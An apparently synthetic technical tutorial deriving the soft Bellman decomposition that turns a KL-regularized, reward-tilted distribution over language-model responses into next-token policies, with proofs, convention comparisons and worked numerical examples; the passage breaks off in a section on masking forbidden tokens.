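# Factoring a reward-tilted distribution over texts into next-token policies: the soft Bellman decomposition

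## The task: sampling a reward-tilted distribution one token at a time

A language model assigns probabilities to text and generates a response one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often adjust such a model so that its responses score higher on some measure of quality, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. An exact formula gives the best possible outcome of this adjustment as a probability distribution over complete responses. But generating a response token by token requires a probability for each candidate next token, given the text so far. The soft Bellman decomposition converts the distribution over complete responses into these next-token probabilities.

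### How a model assigns probability to a response

Write x for the prompt, y for a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and s for a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Given a prefix, the network outputs one real number for every token a in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, ℓ(s,a). The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

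$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp \ell(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp \ell(s,b)}$$

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Anyone who reads a quantity off the logits therefore has to allow for an unknown additive constant at each prefix.

To generate, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

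$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. This is the chain rule of probability, and it also works in reverse. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that every distribution over finished responses of bounded length corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, provided that it gives every response some probability. So a next-token version of the optimum certainly exists. The trouble lies in calculating it.

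### Reward, reference model and KL penalty

The reward R(x,y) is a number that scores a complete response. It may come from a second network trained on human judgments or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people picked the best of four continuations, and the reward network learned to predict their picks. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for both kinds of reward, since they differ only in where the number comes from.

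If one response scores highest, a model that maximizes reward alone will produce it every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward function would not prevent it. A learned reward adds another problem, because it is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

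The usual remedy measures departure from a reference model, π_ref, which is the language model before reward enters (in practice, often one already fine-tuned on example responses). The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}$$

In words: draw responses from π, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under π than under π_ref, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective is then

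$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})$$

The KL coefficient β is a price: each nat of departure has to earn at least β units of reward to be worth making.

The reference π_ref is a distribution over text, so it includes any sampling temperature. Ziegler and colleagues divided the pretrained model's logits by a temperature below 1 (0.7 for their style tasks) and fine-tuned from the modified model. Recomputing their penalty from the raw logits would measure distance from a different model.

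### The tilted target

The distribution that maximizes J is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The tilted target π* is the only policy that maximizes J, because J(π) equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*, and that divergence is zero only when π is π*. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the algebra. Some papers call π* a Gibbs posterior. Korbak and colleagues interpret it through Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

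An example with two possible responses shows the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5. The unnormalized weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739 for B, which sum to Z ≈ 1.639, so the target gives A probability of about 0.55 and B about 0.45. Its expected reward is 0.45, its KL divergence is 0.41 nats, and J is about 0.25. The unchanged reference model has J = 0.1. Always answering B earns the full reward of 1 but has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, so J falls to −0.15.

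Real settings can tilt the distribution much more strongly than that. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their learned reward to have variance 1 on the reference model's output and used β = 0.1 for summarizing news articles. With β = 0.1, a reward one unit higher multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by e¹⁰, about 22,000. For Reddit posts they used β = 0.03, which makes the factor about 3 × 10¹⁴. A target this sharp may put nearly all its probability on responses that the reference model almost never produces.

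Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the tilted distribution, because the constant cancels against Z(x). Rescaling the reward can change the distribution a great deal, and the notation for this scale differs between papers, which can mislead readers. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, multiply their value scores by λ, which corresponds to 1/β. Blondel and colleagues fix β at 1. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, keep β in their objective but write exp(R) instead of the correct exp(R/β) in the optimum.

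### Why the formula is not yet a sampler

The numerator of the target is easy to compute for one finished response. It takes one pass through the reference model for the log-probability and one call to the reward function. Comparing two finished responses is just as easy, since Z(x) cancels in the ratio of their probabilities.

The normalizing constant is a sum over too many sequences to compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of sequences of exactly 100 tokens is 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹. That vocabulary size is realistic. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 32,000 to 128,000 for language models. Short responses don't help much, since even the 24-token continuations in the 2019 experiments allow more than 10¹¹² possibilities.

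Z(x) is the reference model's average of exp(R/β), so a program can estimate it by drawing responses from that model and averaging exp(R/β) over them. Ziegler and colleagues reweighted samples by the same factor, for a small model with a known sentiment reward, to estimate how much reward the optimal policy would earn. They report that the method was impractical at larger KL divergences, and a rough calculation shows why. If the target's KL divergence from the reference model is 10 nats, a typical response from the target is about 22,000 times more probable under the target than under the reference. The responses that dominate the average then appear only about once in tens of thousands of draws.

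Knowing Z(x) would not be enough anyway. The target scores finished texts, and generation requires a token now. Take a reward for positive film reviews and the prefix "The plot is". Should "thin" become less likely? That depends on what follows. Some reviews go on to say that the cast makes up for it, and those may score well. Under the target, the probability of "thin" is the share of weight that falls on responses beginning "The plot is thin", out of all responses beginning "The plot is". Both quantities are sums over every possible ending. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the target as non-causal for this reason. Halfway through a 100-token response there are still about 10²³⁵ endings, and the sums change with each new token. (The soft value of a prefix is, in essence, the logarithm of such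 a sum.)

Blondel and colleagues ask why we should train at all if the optimum is known. General-purpose samplers such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which make a long series of small random changes to a draft, can in principle draw from a distribution without knowing its normalizer. But they are slow and hard to run in parallel, and in practice nobody runs them to convergence. Fine-tuning moves the computation into training by fitting an ordinary next-token model to the target.

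### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that lead to reward, has a standard description for problems like this, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, and rewards. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the version for text. The state is the prefix, starting with just the prompt, and the action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix. The reward is zero at every step until the end-of-sequence token, when it is R(x,y) and the process stops. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so a language model's softmax output is already a policy.

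A prefix and a token determine the next prefix, so all the randomness is in the model's choice of token, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes. Because a prefix records its whole history, only one route leads to each state, and the possible responses form a tree with the prompt at the root and the finished texts at the leaves. Transitions are no longer deterministic once a user or a software tool replies partway through, since the reply is random from the model's side. *SeeUPO* (2026) distinguishes single-turn from multi-turn tasks on this basis.

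An implementation must specify what happens at the length limit. Blondel and colleagues force the end-of-sequence token there, so the probabilities of all allowed responses sum to 1. The reward function also needs a rule for text that ends at an unsuitable point. In the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period in the required range of positions.

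The KL penalty divides up along the response even though the reward does not. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty is too, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[R(x,y)-\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid s_t)}\Big]$$

with s_t for the prefix before token t. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes common practice in these terms, with the reward model's score at the end and the penalty spread over the tokens. A single token's term can be negative, when the tuned model finds that token less likely than the reference model does. Only the average over the tuned model's own choices has to be zero or more.

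### The whole response as one action

A coarser description treats the prompt as the context and the complete response as a single action, chosen and rewarded once. In reinforcement learning, this is a contextual bandit. The tilted target fits this description. With only one decision, there are no later decisions to account for, so an action's value is its reward.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two views agree. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between their next-token distributions, with the expectation taken over prefixes that the tuned model generates. Every model therefore has the same J in both views, so the same model is best in both.

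The agreement holds only without discounting, the common practice of multiplying later rewards by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. At 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Discounting positive rewards would favor short responses, and the tilted target would no longer be the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues set the factor to 1.

The one-action view ranks only complete reviews, so it assigns no value to an unfinished one such as "The plot is". The token-level view assigns a value to every prefix, but that value depends on everything that might follow, so computing it again requires the sums over endings.

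Someone working with the decomposition may face any of six jobs. The first is to compute the next-token probabilities exactly, which is possible when the vocabulary and the length are tiny and provides results to test code against. Computing the soft values for a real model takes too much computation, so the second job is to estimate them from sampled endings or with a trained network. The third is to sample from the target without changing the reference model's weights, by adding estimated values to its logits or by favoring promising partial texts. The fourth is to train a model whose own softmax gives the target's next-token probabilities. Training may stop well short of that. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policy and the estimated optimum after two million sampled continuations, though more training largely closed it. The fifth is to recover the values or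 rewards implied by the probabilities of a model that someone else has already tuned. The sixth is to check the result. Korbak and colleagues distinguish two possible problems, a model that is far from the target and a target that poorly describes what people wanted; the decomposition helps only with the first.

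## Deriving the next-token policy from the sequence target

Under the tilted target, the probability of "thin" after "The plot is" is a ratio of two sums over possible endings. This ratio simplifies to the reference model's probability of "thin" times the exponential of a difference between two soft values. One proof takes the tilted target as given and uses only the rules of probability. The other maximizes the objective J one token at a time, starting from the end of the response, without assuming the target.

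### Prefix masses

Take a prefix s and add up the target's probabilities for all finished responses that begin with it. Call the total M(s), the mass of s. Each of these responses consists of s followed by some completion c. The chain rule splits its reference probability into π_ref(s|x), the probability that the reference model generates s from the prompt, and π_ref(c|s), the probability that it then continues with c. Writing R(sc) for the reward of the finished text, the mass is

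$$M(s)=\sum_c \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(s\mid x)\,\pi_{\rm ref}(c\mid s)\,e^{R(sc)/\beta}=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(s\mid x)}{Z(x)}\sum_c \pi_{\rm ref}(c\mid s)\,e^{R(sc)/\beta}$$

The last sum is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's completions of s. The soft value V(s) is β times the logarithm of that average:

$$V(s)=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{R(sc)/\beta}\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad M(s)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(s\mid x)\,e^{V(s)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

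At the prompt, the average runs over all responses, so V(x) = β log Z(x). At a finished response, no tokens remain to average over, so V equals R.

The target's probability for token a at prefix s is the share of the mass of s that passes through a, which is M(sa)/M(s). The constant Z(x) cancels, and the ratio of π_ref(sa|x) to π_ref(s|x) is π_ref(a|s). What remains is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{V(sa)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

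The difference V(sa) − V(s) is the soft advantage of a. Suppose that exp(R/β) averages 2 over the reference model's completions of "The plot is" and 1 over its completions of "The plot is thin". If the reference model gives "thin" a probability of 0.08, the target halves it to 0.04.

Suppose the weight exp(R/β) is 1 for responses that pass some test and 0 for the rest. The average weight over completions is then the probability that the reference model, continuing from s, will pass. The formula becomes π_ref(a|s) times P(pass|sa)/P(pass|s), which is Bayes' rule for the next token given that the finished response passes. With an ordinary reward, the weights are graded, and their average replaces the probability of passing.

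*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result for language models as Theorem C.2 and proves it with the same ratio of masses. Its reference model is the checkpoint that generated the training data, but the proof works for any model that gives every allowed token positive probability.

### The product telescopes

The token probabilities have to multiply back to the tilted target. For a response of T tokens, let s₁ be the prompt and s_{T+1} the finished response. Then

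$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]\Big)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-V(x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each intermediate value enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final value R(x,y) and the initial value V(x) survive. Since exp(−V(x)/β) is 1/Z(x), the right-hand side is the tilted target. A sum that collapses like this telescopes. The same cancellation works on any stretch of text:

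$$\beta\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid s_t)}=V(s_j)-V(s_i)$$

This is path consistency for a reward that comes only at the end, and several training methods use it as a loss.

The intermediate values cancel whatever they are, so telescoping alone does not identify the soft values. If we assigned arbitrary numbers to the unfinished prefixes but kept R at the end and β log Z(x) at the prompt, the product would still equal the target. But the factors at a given prefix would no longer sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so they would not be probabilities that a program could sample from. Rescaling them at each prefix fixes the sums, but the product then no longer equals the target, because the rescaling constants accumulate differently along different responses. Zhang makes this point about a related rule that tilts each token by an ordinary advantage. The product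 under that rule equals the tilted target only if the accumulated constants are the same for every response. Soft values are the only numbers for which the factors sum to 1 at every prefix without rescaling.

### What the chain rule leaves open

The chain rule factors any distribution over responses into next-token distributions, and the derivation shows what form they take for this target. A general next-token policy needs a separate list of probabilities for each prefix. Here, the reference model and one number per prefix, the soft value, are enough. The tilt on the 50,000 candidate tokens at prefix s comes from the soft values of the 50,000 prefixes they lead to.

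Those numbers can be far more complicated than the reward. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the example of distributions whose unnormalized log-probability is a simple sum of interactions between pairs of variables. Even there, the sums over the remaining variables are complicated functions of everything generated so far, and they depend on the order of the variables. But text has a natural order, and a transformer, the usual network for language models, computes its logits from the whole prefix. So Dai and Du think this factorization fits language models best.

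Even so, for some rewards the factors exist but no practical model could compute them. The derivation guarantees that V(s) is well defined, but not that a model can learn it. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, give cryptographic filters as an example. Checking whether a finished string passes such a filter can be easy, but working out from its first half which next symbol makes passing more likely may amount to breaking the cipher.

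### Working backwards from the last token

The second derivation starts with a smaller problem. Suppose the model has one token left to choose at prefix s, and choosing a earns u(a). Its objective, for a next-token distribution p, is the expected earnings minus the KL penalty:

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)-\beta\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}$$

Define a constant c and a distribution p* by

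$$c=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{u(a)/\beta},\qquad p^*(a)=\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{(u(a)-c)/\beta}$$

The constant c makes p* sum to 1. Taking logarithms of the second definition gives u(a) = c + β log(p*(a)/π_ref(a|s)). When we substitute this for u(a) in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave c − β KL(p‖p*). The divergence is zero only when p is p*, so p* is the only maximizer and c is the maximum. For whole responses, the tilted target is likewise the only maximizer and β log Z(x) is the maximum.

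We now apply this solution at the end of the text, to a prefix s at which every allowed token finishes the response. Choosing token a gives the reward of the finished text, so u(a) = R(sa). The solution gives the best policy at this prefix and the maximum the model can achieve from it, c, which we call V(s).

One token earlier, choosing a at s leads to an unfinished prefix sa. The highest value attainable from there is V(sa), which already subtracts the KL penalties of the later tokens. The policy at sa affects neither the KL penalty at s nor the value attainable after any other token, so the decision at s is another one-token problem, with u(a) = V(sa). Repeating this step back to the prompt solves the whole problem. Blondel and colleagues write the argument as nested maximizations, one for each position, solved from the inside out.

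With Q(s,a) for the value of choosing a at s, the result is

$$Q(s,a)=V(sa),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}$$

and V = R at a finished response. These are the soft Bellman equations. The ordinary Bellman equation, for a model that maximizes reward and pays no penalty, has V(s) = max_a Q(s,a). The soft version puts the logarithm of a weighted sum of exponentials where the maximum was.

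So far V has two definitions, one as the logarithm of an average over completions and one as the most that the model can earn. To see that they agree, exponentiate the middle equation:

$$e^{V(s)/\beta}=\sum_a \pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{V(sa)/\beta}$$

The exponentiated value of a prefix is the reference-weighted average of the exponentiated values one token later. Expanding each of those values in the same way until every branch ends in a finished response gives the reference-weighted average of exp(R/β) over all completions, which is the first definition. Zhang uses the same backward induction to prove that the two definitions agree.

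Each definition of V(s) gives a bound. As a maximum, V(s) equals the expected reward under the target from s onward, minus β times the remaining KL divergence, so it cannot exceed that expected reward. Zhang shows that V(s) also equals the reference model's expected reward from s, plus β times the KL divergence of the reference model's completions from the target's, so it cannot fall below that model's expected reward. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the soft value at the prompt is about 0.25, between the reference model's expected reward of 0.1 and the target's 0.45.

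Working backwards is dynamic programming, which normally saves a lot of computation because many paths pass through the same states and each state needs solving only once. Text prefixes form a tree, so only one path leads to each prefix and there is no such saving. The recursion has to visit every node, and the number of nodes grows exponentially with length, as Blondel and colleagues note in their estimate of the computation required.

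A small table can still hold all the soft values if the reward and the reference model depend only on a small summary of the text. Parshakova and colleagues worked with random strings of 30 binary digits and kept only those that contained a particular substring, in one case 13 digits long. The chance that a string will end up containing the substring depends only on how much of it the string currently matches and how many positions remain. A table of at most 14 × 31 = 434 soft values therefore covers about a billion strings. A finite-state automaton tracks this kind of summary, and Parshakova and colleagues could use one to generate such strings efficiently. A neural reference model and a learned reward can depend on any earlier token, so they generally allow no summary this small.

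### Before language models

The equations come from control theory and reinforcement learning. Emanuel Todorov's linearly solvable decision processes use a KL divergence to penalize a controller for pushing a system away from its passive dynamics, meaning how the system moves when left alone. As Dai and Du explain, this penalty makes the Bellman equation linear in the exponentiated value and turns optimal control into an eigenvalue problem. The averaging equation for exp(V/β) is linear in the same way, and because text never returns to an earlier prefix, a single backward pass solves it.

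Brian Ziebart and colleagues used maximum entropy in 2008 for the inverse problem of recovering a reward function from recorded behavior. Taking the maximum over noisy value estimates tends to select estimates that are too high, and Roy Fox and colleagues developed G-learning to reduce this bias with a soft update.

Many of the methods that language-model papers now use date from 2017. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues developed soft Q-learning for continuous actions such as robot movements. Ofir Nachum and colleagues built a loss from path consistency, and John Schulman and colleagues showed that soft Q-learning and policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, are equivalent under entropy regularization. Sergey Levine's 2018 review presents the field as probabilistic inference, with exponentiated rewards as evidence.

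A year later, Parshakova and colleagues posed the task for sequence models in nearly its present form. They multiplied a base model by an exponential of sequence-level features, then used policy gradients to train an ordinary next-token model to match the product, without computing soft values. Blondel and colleagues later connected the two lines of work by starting from the chain rule, as in the first derivation above, and deriving the soft Bellman equation.

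### Two conventions for Q

This literature defines Q in two ways, one for objectives that reward a policy's entropy, or randomness, and one for objectives that penalize divergence from a given policy. Papers on language models use both definitions, often under the same symbol.

The equations above use the reference-weighted convention, as Zhang does. Q contains only reward and future penalties, and π_ref appears separately in the formulas for V and π*. Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to Q*, instead treat β log π_ref(a|s) as part of the reward for each token and add an entropy bonus. The objective is the same, because the KL divergence from π_ref is minus the policy's entropy minus its average of log π_ref. But the reference model is now inside Q:

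$$Q_{\rm logit}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)$$

In this form the optimal policy is a softmax of Q_logit/β, so a language model's logits can equal Q_logit/β up to a constant at each prefix. Blondel and colleagues set β to 1 and use both conventions, with residual logits excluding the reference model and total logits including it. The soft value V is the same in both.

| | Reference-weighted Q | Logit-form Q |
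|---|---|---|
| Unfinished after a | V(sa) | V(sa) + β log π_ref(a\|s) |
| Finished after a | R | R + β log π_ref(a\|s) |
| V(s) | β log Σ_a π_ref(a\|s) exp(Q/β) | β log Σ_a exp(Q_logit/β) |
| π*(a\|s) | π_ref(a\|s) exp((Q − V)/β) | exp((Q_logit − V)/β) |
| Q minus V | β log(π*/π_ref), positive or negative | β log π*, never positive |
| If reward is the same for every response | Q is the same for every token | Q_logit is β log π_ref plus a constant |
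| Used by | Zhang | Rafailov and colleagues |

Papers call the difference in the Q minus V row an advantage, but only the reference-weighted version measures how far the tuned model has moved from the reference model. The logit-form version is β times a log-probability, so it is negative even for a token that the tuned model has made ten times more likely.

Mixing the conventions leads to large errors. In the example with A and B, the target gives B a probability of 0.45. Inserting a logit-form Q from one paper into the reference-weighted formula of another counts the reference model twice and gives B a probability of 0.08 after renormalizing. Passing a reference-weighted Q through a plain softmax leaves the reference model out and gives 0.88. Both mistakes still produce valid probability distributions, so you can't spot them from the output alone.

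An entropy bonus without a β log π_ref term gives a different objective, whose reference distribution is uniform over finished responses. With a large vocabulary, almost all possible responses have the maximum length, so if every response had the same reward, the optimal policy would nearly always write until it hit the limit.

### Rewards on individual tokens

A reward can include terms for individual tokens, such as a small penalty for each one, as well as a final score for correctness. Let r(s,a) be the reward for adding token a at s, so that R(x,y) is the sum of these rewards along the response. An end-only reward is the special case in which all but the last are zero.

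It is convenient to let V count only the reward still to come. The mass of a prefix then has an extra factor, the exponential of the reward already collected divided by β. In the ratio M(sa)/M(s), all of that past reward cancels except r(s,a), which leaves

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(sa)-V(s)$$

Rafailov and colleagues reach the same relation by rearranging the Bellman equation. The reference-weighted Q becomes r(s,a) + V(sa), and V is 0 at a finished response because no reward remains. Summing r(s,a) + V(sa) − V(s) over the response again gives R(x,y) − V(x).

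Papers differ in the value they give a finished text. The value is R if the reward is assigned to the final state, as in Zhang's equations, and 0 if the reward comes with the last token. Either choice works as long as the code adds the final reward exactly once. If the only reward comes at the end, unfinished prefixes have the same values under both conventions.

Moving reward between tokens without changing any response's total leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because the tilted target depends only on the total. The intermediate values change to offset the moved reward. Rewarding correctness at the token where the answer appears therefore gives the same optimum as rewarding it at the end, though learning from the earlier reward may be easier.

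### Large and small β

When β is large, departing from the reference model is expensive and the target barely moves. The soft value approaches the reference model's average reward from s, with a first correction equal to the variance of that reward divided by 2β. The policy is approximately

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\approx\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\Big(1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[R\mid sa]-\mathbb{E}_{\rm ref}[R\mid s]}{\beta}\Big)$$

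With β = 10 in the example with A and B, the approximation gives B a probability of 0.1090, and the exact value is 0.1094. In this regime, ordinary averages of reward are accurate enough, which makes estimation much easier.

As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches the highest reward of any completion of s, and the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one with a maximum. In this limit, the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie, it divides the probability among them in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model. Parshakova and colleagues therefore describe optimization as an extreme case of low-temperature sampling.

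Zhang bounds how far the soft value can be from this limit. If V_max(s) is the highest attainable reward, H the largest number of tokens that remain and p_min the smallest probability that the reference model gives any allowed token, then

$$V_{\max}(s)-\beta H\log(1/p_{\min})\;\le\;V(s)\;\le\;V_{\max}(s)$$

The lower bound comes from always producing the best completion c and subtracting the penalty for doing so. Using the exact penalty, β log(1/π_ref(c|s)), gives a tighter bound. In the example at β = 0.05, the target produces B almost every time, but the soft value is about 0.885 instead of 1 because the penalty for B is 0.05 × log 10 ≈ 0.115.

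The gap can be large for real text. Suppose the best completion has a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is plausible for a passage of a few dozen tokens. At β = 0.03, as in the Reddit experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the tighter bound still allows V to be 3 units below the best reward, or three standard deviations on their reward scale. So even a small β may be far from the limit in which soft values behave like maximum rewards.

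### Conditions

The derivations rely on five conditions, all of which ordinary single-turn text generation can satisfy.

- Adding a token to a prefix determines the next prefix. This is what makes Q(s,a) equal to V(sa). If a tool or a user replies at random, Q needs an average over replies, and the tilted target may shift the odds of replies that the model does not control.
- There is no discounting. The sum telescopes because V(s_{t+1}) enters one step with the same coefficient, apart from the sign, as it enters the next. A discount factor below 1 spoils the match.
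- Responses have a maximum length. Backward induction needs a last token to start from. In decision problems that can loop forever, the usual proof that a solution exists relies on discounting, as Blondel and colleagues explain. A finite tree of text needs no such help, since the recursion computes the solution directly.
- The reference model gives every allowed token positive probability, and the reward is finite. Otherwise some ratio or logarithm has no definition. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but a sampler that keeps only the 50 likeliest tokens does, and no reward can bring back a token that the reference distribution excludes.
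- One value of β applies throughout, both inside the soft values and in the exponent that uses them, at every position. If β changes partway through a response, the intermediate values no longer cancel. Backward induction still finds the best policy for a penalty that varies by position, but that policy does not multiply out to the tilted target.

Zhang also assumes that the reward is a deterministic function of the prompt and the response. If a judge's scores vary between calls, R in all these formulas has to be the judge's average score for that response. Averaging exp(R/β) over individual scores would favor responses whose scores vary more.

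## A worked example, and four shortcuts that give a different policy

The soft Bellman recursion can be worked by hand when the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, and every response is exactly two tokens long. In this example, β is 1. The reference model's first token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. After A, each token has probability 0.5. After B, A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.1.

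| Response | Reference probability | Reward R | exp(R) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.40 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.087 | 0.315 |
| AB | 0.40 | 1 | 2.718 | 1.087 | 0.315 |
| BA | 0.18 | 0 | 1 | 0.180 | 0.052 |
| BB | 0.02 | 4 | 54.598 | 1.092 | 0.317 |

The products sum to Z = 3.447, and dividing each by Z gives the last column.

### The same answer from soft values

The recursion starts at the second token, where the value of each finished response is its reward:

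$$V(A)=\log(0.5\,e^{1}+0.5\,e^{1})=1,\qquad V(B)=\log(0.9\,e^{0}+0.1\,e^{4})=\log 6.360=1.850$$

One step back, the prompt x has the value

$$V(x)=\log(0.8\,e^{1}+0.2\,e^{1.850})=\log 3.447=1.237$$

which is log Z, as it should be. The next-token probabilities follow from differences of these values:

$$\pi^*(B)=0.2\,e^{1.850-1.237}=0.369,\qquad \pi^*(B\mid B)=0.1\,e^{4-1.850}=0.858$$

Their product is 0.317, the probability of BB in the table.

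Under the reference model, starting with B is a poor choice because nine times out of ten it leads to BA and a reward of 0. The target still raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.369, because the tuned model will follow B with another B 86% of the time.

### Average reward and best reward

Suppose a programmer replaces V(A) and V(B) with the reference model's expected rewards. After A the expected reward is 1, and after B it is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The weights for the first token become 0.8 × e¹ = 2.175 and 0.2 × e^0.4 = 0.298, so the probability of B falls by about 40%, from 0.2 to 0.121. Under the correct rule it nearly doubles.

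The expected reward under the reference model leaves out the effect of tuning on later tokens, as if tuning stopped after the current one. The soft value exceeds this expected reward by a KL term, which is 0 after A, where both completions earn the same reward, and 1.450 after B.

Using the best achievable reward instead makes the opposite mistake. The best rewards are 1 after A and 4 after B, which gives B a probability of 0.834. This rule ignores the KL penalty for reaching the reward of 4. The reference model follows B with another B only one time in ten, so always doing so incurs a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. The target sometimes follows B with something else, which lowers the penalty. After B, its expected reward is 3.434 and its KL penalty is 1.584, so the soft value is 1.850.

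All these rules agree at the second token because the reward is then known exactly, so the differences in the following table come only from the first token.

| Score used for the first token | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference probabilities) | 0.200 | 1.49 | 0.32 | 1.17 |
| Expected reward | 0.121 | 1.29 | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| Best reward | 0.834 | 3.03 | 2.25 | 0.78 |
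| Soft value | 0.369 | 1.90 | 0.66 | 1.24 |

Tilting by expected reward does worse here than leaving the first token's probabilities unchanged. Tilting by best reward gives the most reward, but its KL divergence is so large that J falls below 0.88, the value for the unchanged reference model. All four rows are valid policies, but the residuals of the soft Bellman equation show which ones are wrong.

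The size of the error depends on β. At β = 10, ordinary averages are accurate enough, and the expected-reward rule gives B a probability of 0.1906, compared with the correct 0.1918. At β = 0.1, the correct policy almost always starts with B, but the expected-reward rule does so less than once in a thousand responses. The correct rule raises the probability of B when β is below about 1.97 and lowers it when β is above that. The expected-reward rule lowers it at every β and the best-reward rule raises it at every β, so changing β does not fix either rule in general.

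Zhang proves that neither substitute solves the soft Bellman equations in general. He still builds a training method on expected reward, because tilting by it is a standard improvement step called policy mirror descent. This choice is legitimate but has a different target, because the rule's normalizing constants differ between responses. In the example, the constant at the second token is 0 after A and 1.450 after B.

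*Q♯* (2025) calls guidance by the reference model's expected reward unprincipled for the KL-regularized problem and warns that it can lead to both lower reward and a large KL divergence. The worked example shows only the lower reward. Mudgal and colleagues' Controlled Decoding uses expected reward deliberately, although *Collab* (2025) lists the method among approximations to the optimal Q-function.

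### Masking forbidden tokens

Now drop the rewards and require only that the response end in B. The target is the reference model conditioned on that event, a pass-or-fail test in which exp(V/β) is the probability of ending in B: 0.5 after A and 0.1 after B. The correct first-token probability of A is

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.2\times 0.1}=\frac{0.40}{0.42}=0.952$$

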